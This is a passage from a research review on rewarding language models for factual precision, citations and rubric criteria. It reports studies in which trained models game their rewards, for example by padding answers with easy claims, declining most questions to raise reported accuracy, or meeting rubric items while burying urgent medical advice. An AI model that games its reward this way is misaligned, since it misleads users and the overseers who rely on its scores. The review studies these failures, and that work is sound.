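Jiang and colleagues taught their models to pad, so the experiment shows that the score allows padding but not whether models would pad unprompted. Ordinary answers don't seem to contain much repetition. When *DnDScore* (2024) applied Core's duplicate filter to them, the FActScore changed by no more than two percent in all but one set-up. The score's weakness to padding matters more once a model is trained on it.

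### Training that makes answers shorter

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two small open models with a reward of 1 for an answer if a check supported every claim in it, and 0 otherwise. On questions about a supplied document, one of the models, MiMo-7B, increased its share of answers with no unsupported claims from 35% to about 80%. But its average number of claims per answer fell from 14.2 to about six. Most of the original claims were correct, so the model also lost about half of its supported claims. Wang and colleagues call this an evasive strategy.

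If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing the check, an answer with 14 claims has a 49% chance of earning the reward, and one with six claims has a 74% chance. Wang and colleagues deducted up to 0.2 for answers without enough information, but even after the full penalty, the short answer would earn 0.54 on average, against 0.49 for the long one with no penalty.

They also tried two stronger incentives for detail. One rewarded answers that a language model judged more informative than the untrained model's, but it barely raised the number of claims. They suspect the judge kept preferring the shorter answers because the longer ones contained so many errors. The other rewarded the number of claims relative to the untrained model's. Answers got longer, but accuracy was the lowest of all the versions they compared.

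*From Refuse to Richness* (2026) found a similar effect when only factual support was rewarded. On Qwen3-4B, a measure of how well sources supported the answers rose from 0.214 to 0.412, while coverage of what a good answer should contain fell from 0.459 to 0.334. Another model's answers became much shorter within a few training steps.

Some models go further and decline to answer. Amatya and colleagues tested a model trained with a method called KnowRL, which gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining. Under these rewards, declining scores higher on average whenever the model's chance of being right is below two-thirds. On 500 hard factual questions, the trained model declined 93%, compared with 10% before the training. Its correct answers fell from nine to two, but its reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because accuracy was calculated only on the questions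 it answered.

They also trained a model with a method called FAITH, which starts with supervised training (teaching a model to imitate example answers) on short answers to trivia questions. Asked for biographies, this model wrote three words on average, compared with 274 for the original model. It still had the highest precision of the six models in that test, and by far the lowest F1@20.

### Training that keeps the detail

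Precision rewards don't always shorten answers. In one counterexample, *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and tested it on six sets of fact-seeking questions. They measured claim precision and detail level, meaning the number of supported claims in an answer. They also calculated a win rate by having a stronger model, GPT-4o, choose between each answer and the one the model gave before this training.

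In the first stage, supervised training, the model wrote ten answers to each question, and the researchers trained it on the most precise one. Average precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the average number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5, probably because the most precise of ten answers tends to be short.

They then trained on pairs of answers, one more precise than the other, using only pairs of similar length so the model wouldn't learn that shorter is better. This prevented short answers, and detail recovered. Precision rose 22.8 points above the untrained model's, but the win rate fell to 37.8%.

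The best results came from reinforcement learning on answers that the model wrote during training. The reward was

S ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × J

where S is the number of supported claims and T the total. J is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to the untrained model's and 0 otherwise. So the first term rewards precision, the second detail and the third relevance and general quality. Chen and colleagues tested different combinations:

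| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The headline result, a gain of 23.1 points in precision with 23% more detail, comes from the version that used the precision and relevance terms without the detail term. The relevance term kept answers on the subject but didn't add detail, since rewarding precision alone produced slightly more. Without the relevance term, the model earned reward with true statements that had little to do with the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version replied that he was an immigration attorney and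 then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

Adding a reward for detail without the relevance term made this worse. Precision and detail were both higher than when only precision was rewarded, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. Judged on those two factual measures alone, this version would rank best of the first four in the table.

The win rates come from a language model, and no people checked the answers. Most of the questions asked for facts, so the experiment can show that a model drifts into irrelevant facts but provides little evidence about whether it drops judgments.

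### An attempt to reproduce the result

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent attempt to reproduce five methods of training for factual accuracy. One of these, which they call FactGRPO, uses the same method, reward and starting model as *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on a set of general questions, compared with gains of 21.2 and 19.5 in the original paper. Detail fell from 12.1 to 10.9 supported claims on biographies and from 20.0 to 18.1 on the general questions.

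This is weak evidence against the method, because Amatya and colleagues trained for 400 steps, about 11% of the original number, and adjusted only a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The reward hardly rose during the run, so the model had barely begun to learn from it. They had predicted a much smaller gain because of the limited training, and they say the run doesn't test the method itself. Their first run also left out the relevance term, but a second run that included it gave almost the same results.

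The run does support one finding of the original study, that most of the loss of detail came in the supervised stage. On biographies, the average number of supported claims fell from 12.0 to 10.3 after supervised training, and to 10.1 after reinforcement learning.

The researchers also found that 36% of the model's biographies contained true claims that didn't address the request, and that answers with more of these claims earned more reward. But the other methods that wrote full-length answers had similar rates. The untrained model also lost precision when the researchers filtered out irrelevant claims, from 35% to 28% on biographies. So the reward would favour irrelevant facts, but this short run doesn't show that it led the model to add them. Also, only 55% of the claims the filter removed were irrelevant according to the human labels.

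### When precision costs detail

Whether answers shrink depends largely on how the reward changes when the model adds another claim. Let q be the chance that the checker confirms it.

- **All-or-nothing reward:** the expected reward is multiplied by q, so an extra claim never helps.
- **Plain precision, S ÷ T:** the claim helps on average only if q is higher than the answer's current precision. If every claim so far is supported, no addition can help.
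- **Smoothed precision, S ÷ (T + 1):** the claim helps if q is higher than the current score. Answer B scores 4 ÷ 5, so any claim with a better than 80% chance is worth adding.

Chen and colleagues added the 1 to avoid dividing by zero, but as Amatya and colleagues point out, it also gives longer answers a higher score at the same precision. That may be why rewarding precision alone didn't shorten the answers in the original experiment. The 1 doesn't prevent padding, because a model gains most by adding claims the checker is almost certain to confirm. Under this reward, answer C would score 0.91 and answer A 0.64.

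One remedy is to reward an answer for containing particular facts. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a 14-billion-parameter model answer each question eight times. They checked the claims against Wikipedia and made a checklist of the supported ones, leaving out duplicates and unimportant items. The reward combined coverage of the checklist with a second model's estimate of how truthful the answer was. Training on the truthfulness estimate alone raised precision on one test from 43.5% to 72.4%, but recall fell from 0.661 to 0.369. Training on both raised precision to 55.2% and recall to 0.681.

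When Li and colleagues gave more weight to truthfulness and less to the checklist, precision generally rose and recall fell. Their win rates need some caution because the judge may simply have favoured fuller answers. On one set of questions, a version trained only on the checklist won 95% of comparisons with the untrained model, although its precision was slightly lower. A checklist made from Wikipedia also can't include a judgment about a particular damp wall.

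Another option is to penalise the model for moving away from its original version. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) adds this penalty to an all-or-nothing reward. The penalty is meant to preserve the correct answers the model already gave.

Shorter answers aren't always worse, and some people would gladly give up detail for reliability. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to let users choose how much to give up. When they told Mistral 7B to include only information it was 90% confident in, 3.8% of its biographies reached 90% precision, compared with 5.5% without the instruction. So they took the model's own answers, removed the facts it was least sure of until the rest met a target, and trained it to imitate the results. After that, 12.6% of biographies met the 90% target, and 23.6% were fully supported when the user asked for that, up from none. At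 the same level of precision, the trained model usually gave slightly more facts than the prompted one. Most answers still missed their target, and they tested only biographies.

None of these rewards does much to encourage including the sentence about the damp. If the sentence has a 10% chance of passing the check, adding it to answer A would lower the smoothed precision from 0.64 to 0.59 on average. The relevance term could make up for this, but with μ at 0.1, the sentence would have to add about 45 percentage points to the answer's chance of beating the untrained model's answer.

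## Judgments left out of answers that must cite everything

Requiring a citation for every statement discourages the sentence about the damp in much the same way as rewarding claim precision does. An adviser that must cite everything can leave the sentence out or attach a source that doesn't support it.

Most studies of this compare finished products or different prompts. They can show whether thoroughly cited answers tend to contain less judgment, but not whether training with a citation reward would remove judgments the model would otherwise make.

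### Search chatbots in 2023

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, audited four chatbots that searched the web and cited their sources: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. They asked each one 1,450 questions, ranging from song titles to essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. Thirty-four people rated how helpful the answers seemed and checked them against the cited pages. Every statement about the world needed a source, even one as obvious as "The Pope is Catholic". On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences (citation recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (citation precision).

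The systems with better citations tended to seem less useful. Perceived usefulness had a correlation of −0.96 with citation precision and −0.53 with citation recall, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation. But each correlation is based on four pairs of averages, and average usefulness ranged only from 4.34 to 4.62 out of 5. The negative correlation with recall also depends entirely on YouChat, which supported 11.1% of its sentences with citations and got the highest usefulness rating. Among the other three, the systems that supported more of their sentences seemed more useful.

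Liu, Zhang and Liang suspected that copying explained the pattern. Systems whose sentences stayed closer to the wording of their sources had more precise citations, but the copied text didn't always answer the question. One All Souls question was whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society. Bing Chat gave two well-cited sentences about biological evolution and then asked what the user thought. YouChat cited nothing but did address the question, answering cautiously that society develops through a combination of both.

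Copying often worked well. On popular debate questions, the chatbots gave balanced answers because they had found web pages with lists of pros and cons. The chatbots struggled when no page already contained an answer. Citations fully supported 65.9% of sentences when a Wikipedia paragraph contained a short answer to the question, compared with 44.3% for the All Souls essays. Liu, Zhang and Liang didn't think the trade-off was fundamental and expected that someone could build a system that was both useful and reliably cited.

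### Five steps from copying to free writing

An extractive answer consists of passages from the sources, like a page of search results. An abstractive answer rewords and combines what the sources contain, and may add to it. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, defined five steps from one to the other. Suppose the house buyer's adviser has a price comparison showing the £15,000 discount, and also a builder's quote of £18,000 for the damp:

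| Step | What the answer may do | What the buyer might read |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | List passages from the sources | The price comparison and the builder's quote, in full |
| Quoted | Join short, exact quotations with a few linking words | The house is "£15,000 below similar homes" and the builder would charge "£18,000 to treat the damp". |
| Paraphrased | Reword the quotations, keeping all their information and adding none | Similar homes cost £15,000 more, and a builder has priced the damp treatment at £18,000. |
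| Entailed | Also drop information and draw conclusions that follow from the quotations | Fixing the damp will cost more than the discount saves. |
| Abstractive | Also add claims that no cited source supports | Damp like this often comes from a leaking pipe, so have the plumbing checked before you sign. |

A sentence paraphrases the quotations it cites if each implies the other, but it is entailed as long as the quotations imply it. The conclusion about the cost is entailed, so it passes a strict citation rule, and the buyer can check it by comparing two figures. But it is entailed only because a builder has already priced the job. Without that price, the same sentence would be abstractive. The rule therefore excludes only conclusions whose premises nobody has written down.

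To compare the steps, Worledge and colleagues had GPT-4 write a quoted answer from a set of source passages, then rewrite it in paraphrased, entailed and abstractive versions. The passages served as the extractive version. The researchers also tested two other systems. In one, GPT-4 answered without sources and a Google tool looked for citations afterwards. The other was Google's Gemini chatbot, with citations from its "double-check" feature.

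The seven systems answered 480 questions of four kinds: ordinary Google searches, similar questions with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader, questions that required combining facts from several sources, and medical questions from consumers. Thirty-one crowd workers rated how useful each answer seemed, from 1 to 3. They also judged whether the citations fully supported each sentence, while the researchers timed them.

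As the answers became more abstractive, perceived usefulness rose by as much as 200%, the maximum possible on a scale from 1 to 3. The share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as 50%, and checking a sentence took up to three times as long. All three figures come from the system that looked for citations after writing, so they partly reflect that method, not just how abstractive the answers were.

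We learn more about judgment from the smaller steps. Usefulness rose markedly between the paraphrased and entailed versions, while the share of citations that supported something in their sentence stayed between 95% and 100% across all the versions built from the same quotations. Gemini's answers seemed about as useful as the entailed ones, but only 15% of its sentences had full support. Most of the benefit of freer writing therefore didn't depend on giving up citations. Freer writing did make checking slower, though. Even paraphrasing the quotations added more than 40% to the time.

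One question asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer gave the nationality of each film and each director but didn't say whether the directors' countries matched. The entailed answer began with "No". The researchers examined 40 low-rated quoted answers to questions of this kind, which needed several sources, and 21 gave the premises without the conclusion. On the other three kinds of question, at most 10% of the low-rated answers did this.

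These conclusions are much easier to reach than the one about the damp, since anyone could draw them from the quotations. Even the medical questions came with articles that contained the answer. The crowd workers rated how useful an answer seemed, often without knowing enough to tell whether it was right. The study shows that allowing only quotations removes useful conclusions, but it provides little evidence about judgments that the sources leave open.

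Worledge and colleagues recommend different steps for different uses:

- **High stakes, and the sources already put the information well:** extractive or quoted answers, for example to help lawyers find legal documents or researchers find papers.
- **High stakes, but the information needs rewriting:** paraphrased or entailed answers, for example to turn a conversation with a patient into medical notes or to simplify a contract.
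- **Low stakes:** abstractive answers, for example to suggest slogans or ideas for gifts.

They add that none of the steps was both highly useful and easy to check, so experts still need to review high-stakes answers. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) similarly found that citations helped most with short, verifiable answers and less with long, free-form ones. The house buyer's question is one of the high-stakes uses that need rewriting. Without a builder's quote, an answer entailed by its sources can't estimate the cost of the damp, but it could point out that they give no estimate, which might send the buyer to a builder.

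A later comparison suggests that better citations don't have to mean less content. In *DeepScholar-Bench*, Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked AI systems to write the related-work sections of 63 recent research papers from their abstracts. They scored how many essential facts from the published section each version included, and how many sentences were fully supported by citations in or next to them. OpenAI's Deep Research, a product that searches the web and writes long reports, included 39.2% of the facts but supported only 13.8% of its sentences. The researchers' own system, which filters and ranks sources before it writes, included 38.4% of the facts and supported 76.0% of its sentences. These are again finished systems that differ in many ways. The main content measure also counts facts, so a section could score well without explaining which earlier papers mattered most.

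### A source and page for every claim

Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) tested judgment more directly in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* They gave three AI tools 102 articles that mention the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. The tools were the summer 2026 versions of OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's NotebookLM. Schultz had already led a published review of the same articles, but the tools weren't given that review.

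The prompt called for a critical synthesis on ten themes, such as the origin of the air and the disagreements between authors. The tools had to give a source and page number for every claim, use no outside knowledge, and write "Not established by the provided sources" where there was no evidence. They also had to label each statement as a direct finding, an author's interpretation or an inference across articles.

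Two experts then scored the results on five criteria, from 1 to 5, without knowing which tool had written which. Reviewer A was Schultz, and Reviewer B was a storm researcher who had no part in the published review. Their average scores for veracity and insight were:

| Tool | A: veracity | A: insight | B: veracity | B: insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Codex | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
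| Claude Code | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Both reviewers rated every tool higher for veracity than for insight, as the streetlight argument predicts. Reviewer B gave all three between 3.6 and 3.8 for veracity and between 2.3 and 2.5 for insight, and called the results "fine, but quite uninsightful". But Reviewer A gave Claude Code 4.3 for veracity and 4.2 for insight, so at least one expert thought a synthesis written under these rules could be both accurate and insightful. The reviewers gave the same rating only 24% of the time. Reviewer A knew the literature best but may have been too close to it.

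Al Kalbani and colleagues partly blame their own prompt. Each of its rules about evidence penalised unsupported statements, and none rewarded a justified interpretation. Only one of the three labels, for inference across articles, allowed a tool to reason beyond what a single article reported, and the prompt didn't define that label. They think the tools were therefore cautious, and that the rules made quoting the safest way to comply and paraphrasing risky.

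Some details don't fit this explanation well. Codex used no direct quotations and NotebookLM only two, both with errors. Claude Code quoted extensively, yet it got the highest insight scores from both reviewers. The prompt also didn't stop the tools from making unsupported judgments. It prohibited calling anything a consensus unless the articles showed it, but NotebookLM still wrote of "absolute consensus", and Reviewer A found all three tools' language on that theme too confident.

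The rules also left some room for inference. The last theme was gaps in the research. NotebookLM only repeated gaps stated in the articles, but Codex and Claude Code also inferred gaps from what the articles lacked. Several of these were close to the recommendations in the published review, such as tracing where the air came from across many events. The prompt may have helped, because four of its ten themes reflected concerns from that review.

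The tools may be worse at judging what matters than at finding text. In a separate task, they built a database of the 102 articles with a supporting quotation for each. Every quotation from Codex and Claude Code was word for word. All three tools recognised the 18 articles that dealt with the Spanish plume in depth, but they also put between 40% and 79% of the 84 passing mentions in that category, although the task explicitly asked them to separate the two. Claude Code's synthesis also covered all 18, but only by citing 79 of the 102 articles. Al Kalbani and colleagues argue that a review is meant to judge the literature, and that citing everything fails to do this.

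Citations also don't help when the sources are wrong. Several of the articles describe the plume as warm and moist, but the original definition is warm, dry air above a moist layer. One synthesis repeated the mistake. A reader who checked its citations would have found the same description in the cited articles, and only someone who knew the subject could have told which articles to believe.

Al Kalbani and colleagues ran each tool once and tried only one wording of the prompt, so there is no run without the citation rules to compare with. A second prompt that also asked for interpretation would have been an easy way to find out how much insight the rules kept out of the answers. That would still only test an instruction, and a reward could have a larger effect because it changes what the model does by default, including when nobody asks for citations.

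### Putting citations in the reward

Rewarding correct answers alone doesn't seem to improve citations. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) studied post-rationalised citations, in which a model cites a passage that wasn't the source of its statement. It compared three search agents, trained with reinforcement learning to give verifiably correct answers, with the models they started from. The rate of post-rationalised citations didn't clearly change in 11 of 12 comparisons and rose by about three percentage points in the other. The rewards didn't depend on whether a citation matched the source of the statement. A developer who wants better citations probably has to reward them directly, and then decide which sentences need one.

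The 2023 audit required a source for almost everything. *WebCiteS* (2024), a study of summaries of Chinese search results, noted that earlier automatic scores had also assumed that every sentence needs a citation. Its own score exempts some introductory and concluding sentences, but only if a model classifies them as entailed by other text. The exemption could cover a conclusion drawn from cited facts, but not a new judgment.

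Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DeepRubric*, built a wider exemption into a training reward. They trained an 8-billion-parameter open model to search for sources and write research reports, with this reward:

R = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × searching

To calculate the citation part, a program splits the report into claims, and a language model acting as a judge helps to score each one from 0 to 1. A cited claim gets full marks if its sources are relevant and fully support it. An uncited claim scores 0 if the judge decides it needed a citation and 1 otherwise. Zhu and colleagues describe the exempt claims as transitions, summaries and reasoning steps. An uncited reasoning step can therefore score as high as a perfectly cited fact, which removes the incentive to replace reasoning with cited facts.

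The judge's instructions are stricter than this description. They require a citation for any sentence that introduces a concrete fact, a number, a comparison or an attribution. They exempt introductory phrases, transitions, restatements of the question and summaries of claims that already have citations, but don't mention reasoning steps. "Fixing the damp will cost more than the discount saves" is a comparison, so the judge would probably require a citation. If the report had already cited the builder's quote and the size of the discount, the sentence might count as a summary and be exempt.

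The penalty for an uncited claim is small. Suppose a report has nine perfectly cited facts and adds the sentence about the damp without a source. The average score per claim falls from 1 to 0.9. That average makes up 60% of the citation part, which is 20% of the reward, so the report loses 0.012. A training question has seven rubric criteria on average, so if their weights are equal, meeting one of them is worth about 0.071, roughly six times as much. If the rubric gives credit for comparing the repair with the discount, including the sentence raises the total reward. If it doesn't, including the sentence lowers the reward slightly.

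About 42% of the criteria in the training data reward comparison, synthesis or reasoning, so the rubric often rewards more than facts. The other 40% of the citation part rewards the form of the citations. A report scores higher if its citations point to sources the model actually retrieved, if it cites at least six different sources, and if the citations are spread evenly through the text. Even spacing makes a report look well founded but doesn't improve the support for its claims.

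Before reinforcement learning, the model had learned the report format from 200 examples. During reinforcement learning, its citation precision on one benchmark rose from 83.9 to 91.5 and its citation recall from 61.4 to 72.2. On another benchmark, its score for depth of analysis rose from 36.0 to 41.8. So training with a citation reward as one component can improve citations without making analysis shallower, at least according to automatic judges. Zhu and colleagues compared different ways of writing the rubrics but kept the citation reward the same. The depth score might have risen more without that reward, and there is no way to tell how much the exemption contributed.

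### Automatic judges that prefer figures to explanation

A judge of the whole report could in principle give credit for a good explanation with or without a citation. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI models do this job in *DeepResearch RewardBench*. They collected reports on the same research questions from different AI systems, ranked them with detailed rubrics and had people with PhD-level training check the rankings. AI judges then had to pick the better report without seeing the rubric. Seven large language models picked the higher-ranked report in 75% to 92% of pairs. Reward models of the kind developers often use in training did worse, with the best at 68%.

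One of the mistakes looks a lot like the streetlight effect. The question was about improving small AI models through reinforcement learning or distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's answers. A third of the rubric's weight was on points explaining why distillation works better. The higher-ranked report covered all of these points and the other covered none. But all three judges in the error analysis preferred the other report, which had more sources, newer sources and specific benchmark results, such as a rise from 63% to 80% on a maths test.

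Liu, Zhong and colleagues don't show how common this is. They sorted 52 wrong judgments by cause and put 63.5% in the same category as this one, but that category covers any judgment of a report on features outside the core of the rubric. Their example involved a preference for fresh citations and figures over explanation, and they don't report how many of the other cases did. The 52 judgments also came from 20 hard cases that they selected by hand.

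A reader who cared about evidence might have agreed with the judges' preference in the example. The report the judges chose met a criterion on experimental evidence that the higher-ranked one missed, and the higher-ranked report's 21 references were all to one paper and one blog post.

A much smaller category, four of the 52 judgments (7.7%), concerns sources directly. It covers judges that overlook or excuse missing or invented references, often because the report gives precise numbers. In one case, a report with no references mentioned a "60.82% power reduction" and a paper in *Nature Communications*. The judge, a Gemini model, preferred this report to one with 40 real references because it was more specific, though the judge acknowledged that the citations might not be real. Another 7.7% of the mistakes came from treating length, headings and diagrams as signs of depth.

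Links themselves seem to matter little. Language models judged the reports about as accurately after Liu, Zhong and colleagues removed the web addresses. The reports would still contain figures and journal names, though, which a model could learn to supply if judges like these scored its reports during training.

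## Training against checklists of criteria

The judges in those cases had no list of what a good report should contain. A judge with a rubric has to mark each criterion, so a report that leaves out the explanation should lose credit even if it is full of figures. Rubrics can also reward things that claim precision ignores, such as advice. Developers mostly use rubrics for questions without an answer key, and training on them can work well. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which training on rubrics gave scores up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, than training on overall ratings.

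But the criteria can be wrong. *ImpossibleRubrics* also describes an AI-written rubric that gave full credit for stating a probability of 0.0%, on the grounds that there had been no trials, and less credit to an answer that kept to the evidence.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

Presence-based criteria reward an answer for containing something, and absence-based criteria penalise errors or unwanted content. The usual reward is a weighted average of the two:

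R = (P + A) ÷ W

P is the total weight of the presence-based criteria that the answer meets, A is the total weight of the absence-based criteria that it meets, and W is the total weight of all the criteria.

Suppose the house buyer's adviser writes two answers. The long one gives the floor area and the last sale price, mentions the damp, recommends a survey, and includes an invented repair cost of £2,000. The short one says only that fixing the damp will probably cost more than the discount saves, so the buyer should have a surveyor look at it before signing.

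| Criterion | Weight | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the floor area | 2 | Yes | No |
| Gives the last sale price | 2 | Yes | No |
| Mentions the damp | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends a survey | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Doesn't invent a repair cost | 1 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.9** | **0.6** |

The long answer scores much higher, although its invented price makes the house look like a bargain. The short answer gets credit for mentioning the damp, but no more for its judgment about the discount. A model trained on this reward would learn to write the long answer.

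### Weak and strong verifiers

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, ran the closest direct test of this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions or 19,806 science questions, each with its own rubric. In each subject, one copy trained with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models graded the same answers against the same rubrics, without affecting the reward. On the model's answers before this training, the strong verifier agreed with the panel on about 92% of criteria in both subjects, while the weak one agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

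The weak verifier often gave credit for criteria that the answer hadn't met, and this got worse during training. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak verifier, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. With the strong verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upwards. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern as the small model when trained with the weak verifier on medical questions.

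About a third of the wrong credits went to answers that met one part of a criterion and skipped another. A further 17% went to answers that made the main claim but left out the reason, contrast or qualification that the criterion required. Such mistakes matter for judgments. An answer that merely mentions the damp and the discount might get credit even if the house rubric asked for an explanation of why the damp may cost more than the discount. Both verifiers made these mistakes in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

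### A good verifier with an incomplete rubric

A better verifier didn't solve the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong verifier and compared its answers to 500 questions with the original model's. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. When the panel gave a holistic judgment, meaning a verdict on the whole answer without a rubric, it preferred the original on 78.4%. The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

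| Quality | Original model | Change after training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | −2.91 |
| Safety | 5.76 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | −1.02 |

The weak verifier still did more damage. By one panel member's ratings, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues the opposite, that this stage of training is robust to wrong rewards.

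The holistic judges' instructions partly determined what they valued. The judges had to count false claims, and to score an answer that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter one that is fully accurate. The scale for factual correctness also depended on the number of errors, not the share of claims that were wrong, so a longer answer with the same error rate would get a lower rating. This may explain much of the fall in correctness, because answers to a given question that met more presence-based criteria tended to contain more wrong claims but had about the same error rate.

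A reader might still be right to object to a longer answer with the same proportion of errors, because five wrong claims about medication are worse than two.

### What the rubrics rewarded

To explain the gap, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from the medical rubrics. Criteria that check for the presence of something made up 90.2% of the weight, and those that check for the absence of something made up 8.6%. The rest were unclassified. They point out that it is fairly easy to list the facts and warnings an answer should contain, but much harder to list every way it could be misleading, bloated or overconfident.

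During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Criteria that asked for safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, improved the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Criteria that asked for a specific factual statement carried about half of the total weight, but the model met only 33.7% of them after training, up from 21.1%. A disclaimer is easy to add to almost any medical answer, but the model has to know a specific fact to state it.

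*Rubric Dropout* reproduces one full rubric from the same collection. The question is at what age children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation, and one sentence would answer it. The rubric has 16 criteria. One requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", another a section titled "Upper Age Limit", and a third a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors. Two criteria ask for a brief answer that sticks to the age range, but a model can score higher by failing those two and meeting the others.

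The average medical answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The AI in the multitask model has a fixed budget, but this one could keep what it would have written before and add more. The bias appeared as extra content, much like the padding that inflates factual scores. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't count judgments before and after training, so we can't tell whether any disappeared. Even if none did, a patient who has to read nearly three times as much may miss the important sentence.

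The evidence for this explanation is correlational. Answers that met more presence-based criteria were longer and made more claims, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a model on a more balanced rubric to see whether the problem shrank. They also ran each setup only once, so they don't know how much the results vary between runs. All the judges were language models. In a separate check, the models on the panel agreed with medical and science experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with each other, but nobody asked people to compare whole answers.

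They also tested the medical model on HealthBench questions, where its overall rating fell by only 0.24 points and its answers became two-thirds longer. They consider this milder result consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which absence-based criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. But the model wasn't trained on those rubrics and the holistic judges weren't shown them, so the balance can't explain the smaller drop in ratings, which more likely comes from the questions.

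### Adding up the points

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical rubrics, three times each, and measured their coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that doctors wrote and the training never used, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. For the smaller model, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

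In one answer, the advice to call the emergency number first appeared after 2,165 characters. Advice can lose most of its value when it comes that late, even though the answer still includes it. Asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the doctors' criteria for the case.

The researchers blame the addition. When a reward adds up separate criteria, an answer that misses the most important one can earn the credit back with several easy ones. To test this without training anything, they edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed:

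| Edit to the answer | Change in reward (points) |
|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

Rewording an answer changed the reward by about one point, so deleting the most important advice lowered the reward no more than a paraphrase might. This is probably the clearest measurement of the incentive behind the streetlight effect. The reward rises when an answer includes a name that the verifier can spot, but hardly falls when the answer leaves out the decision the patient needed.

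Next, they kept the criteria word for word and changed other things. Halving the length limit cut the answers by 42%, but appropriateness only reached 27.1, which suggests that shorter answers alone were not the solution. Changing the criteria's weights gave 25.3. Awarding credit for a group of criteria only when an answer met all of them gave 34.9, and having the verifier read the whole checklist and assign one score gave 36.7. The researchers' own method, ProRubric, groups criteria by stage of the consultation and cancels a group's credit if the answer meets a disqualifying condition, such as delaying urgent care. It scored 36.8 and also had higher coverage than the ordinary rubric reward.

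So how the criteria are added up accounts for about a third of the loss in medicine, and most of the rest remains unexplained. ProRubric still adds up its group scores, and its answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's. The untrained model scored higher on appropriateness, but its cautious answers missed most of the detailed criteria.

The effect varied by subject. On 200 questions from each field, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Two AI judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model's answers in writing. Both also preferred the trained model in dialogue, one only narrowly, but preferred the untrained model in medicine. Nobody has explained why writing improved.

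### Making rubrics harder to exploit

*Rubric Dropout*, also led by researchers at Scale AI, tries to stop the model from relying on tricks that satisfy the same criteria every time. At each training step, a program randomly drops some of the criteria, usually 30% to 50%, and scores all the answers to a question on the rest. A model that opens every answer with a tidy summary to satisfy a criterion like "well-organized" then gets credit for the summary only some of the time.

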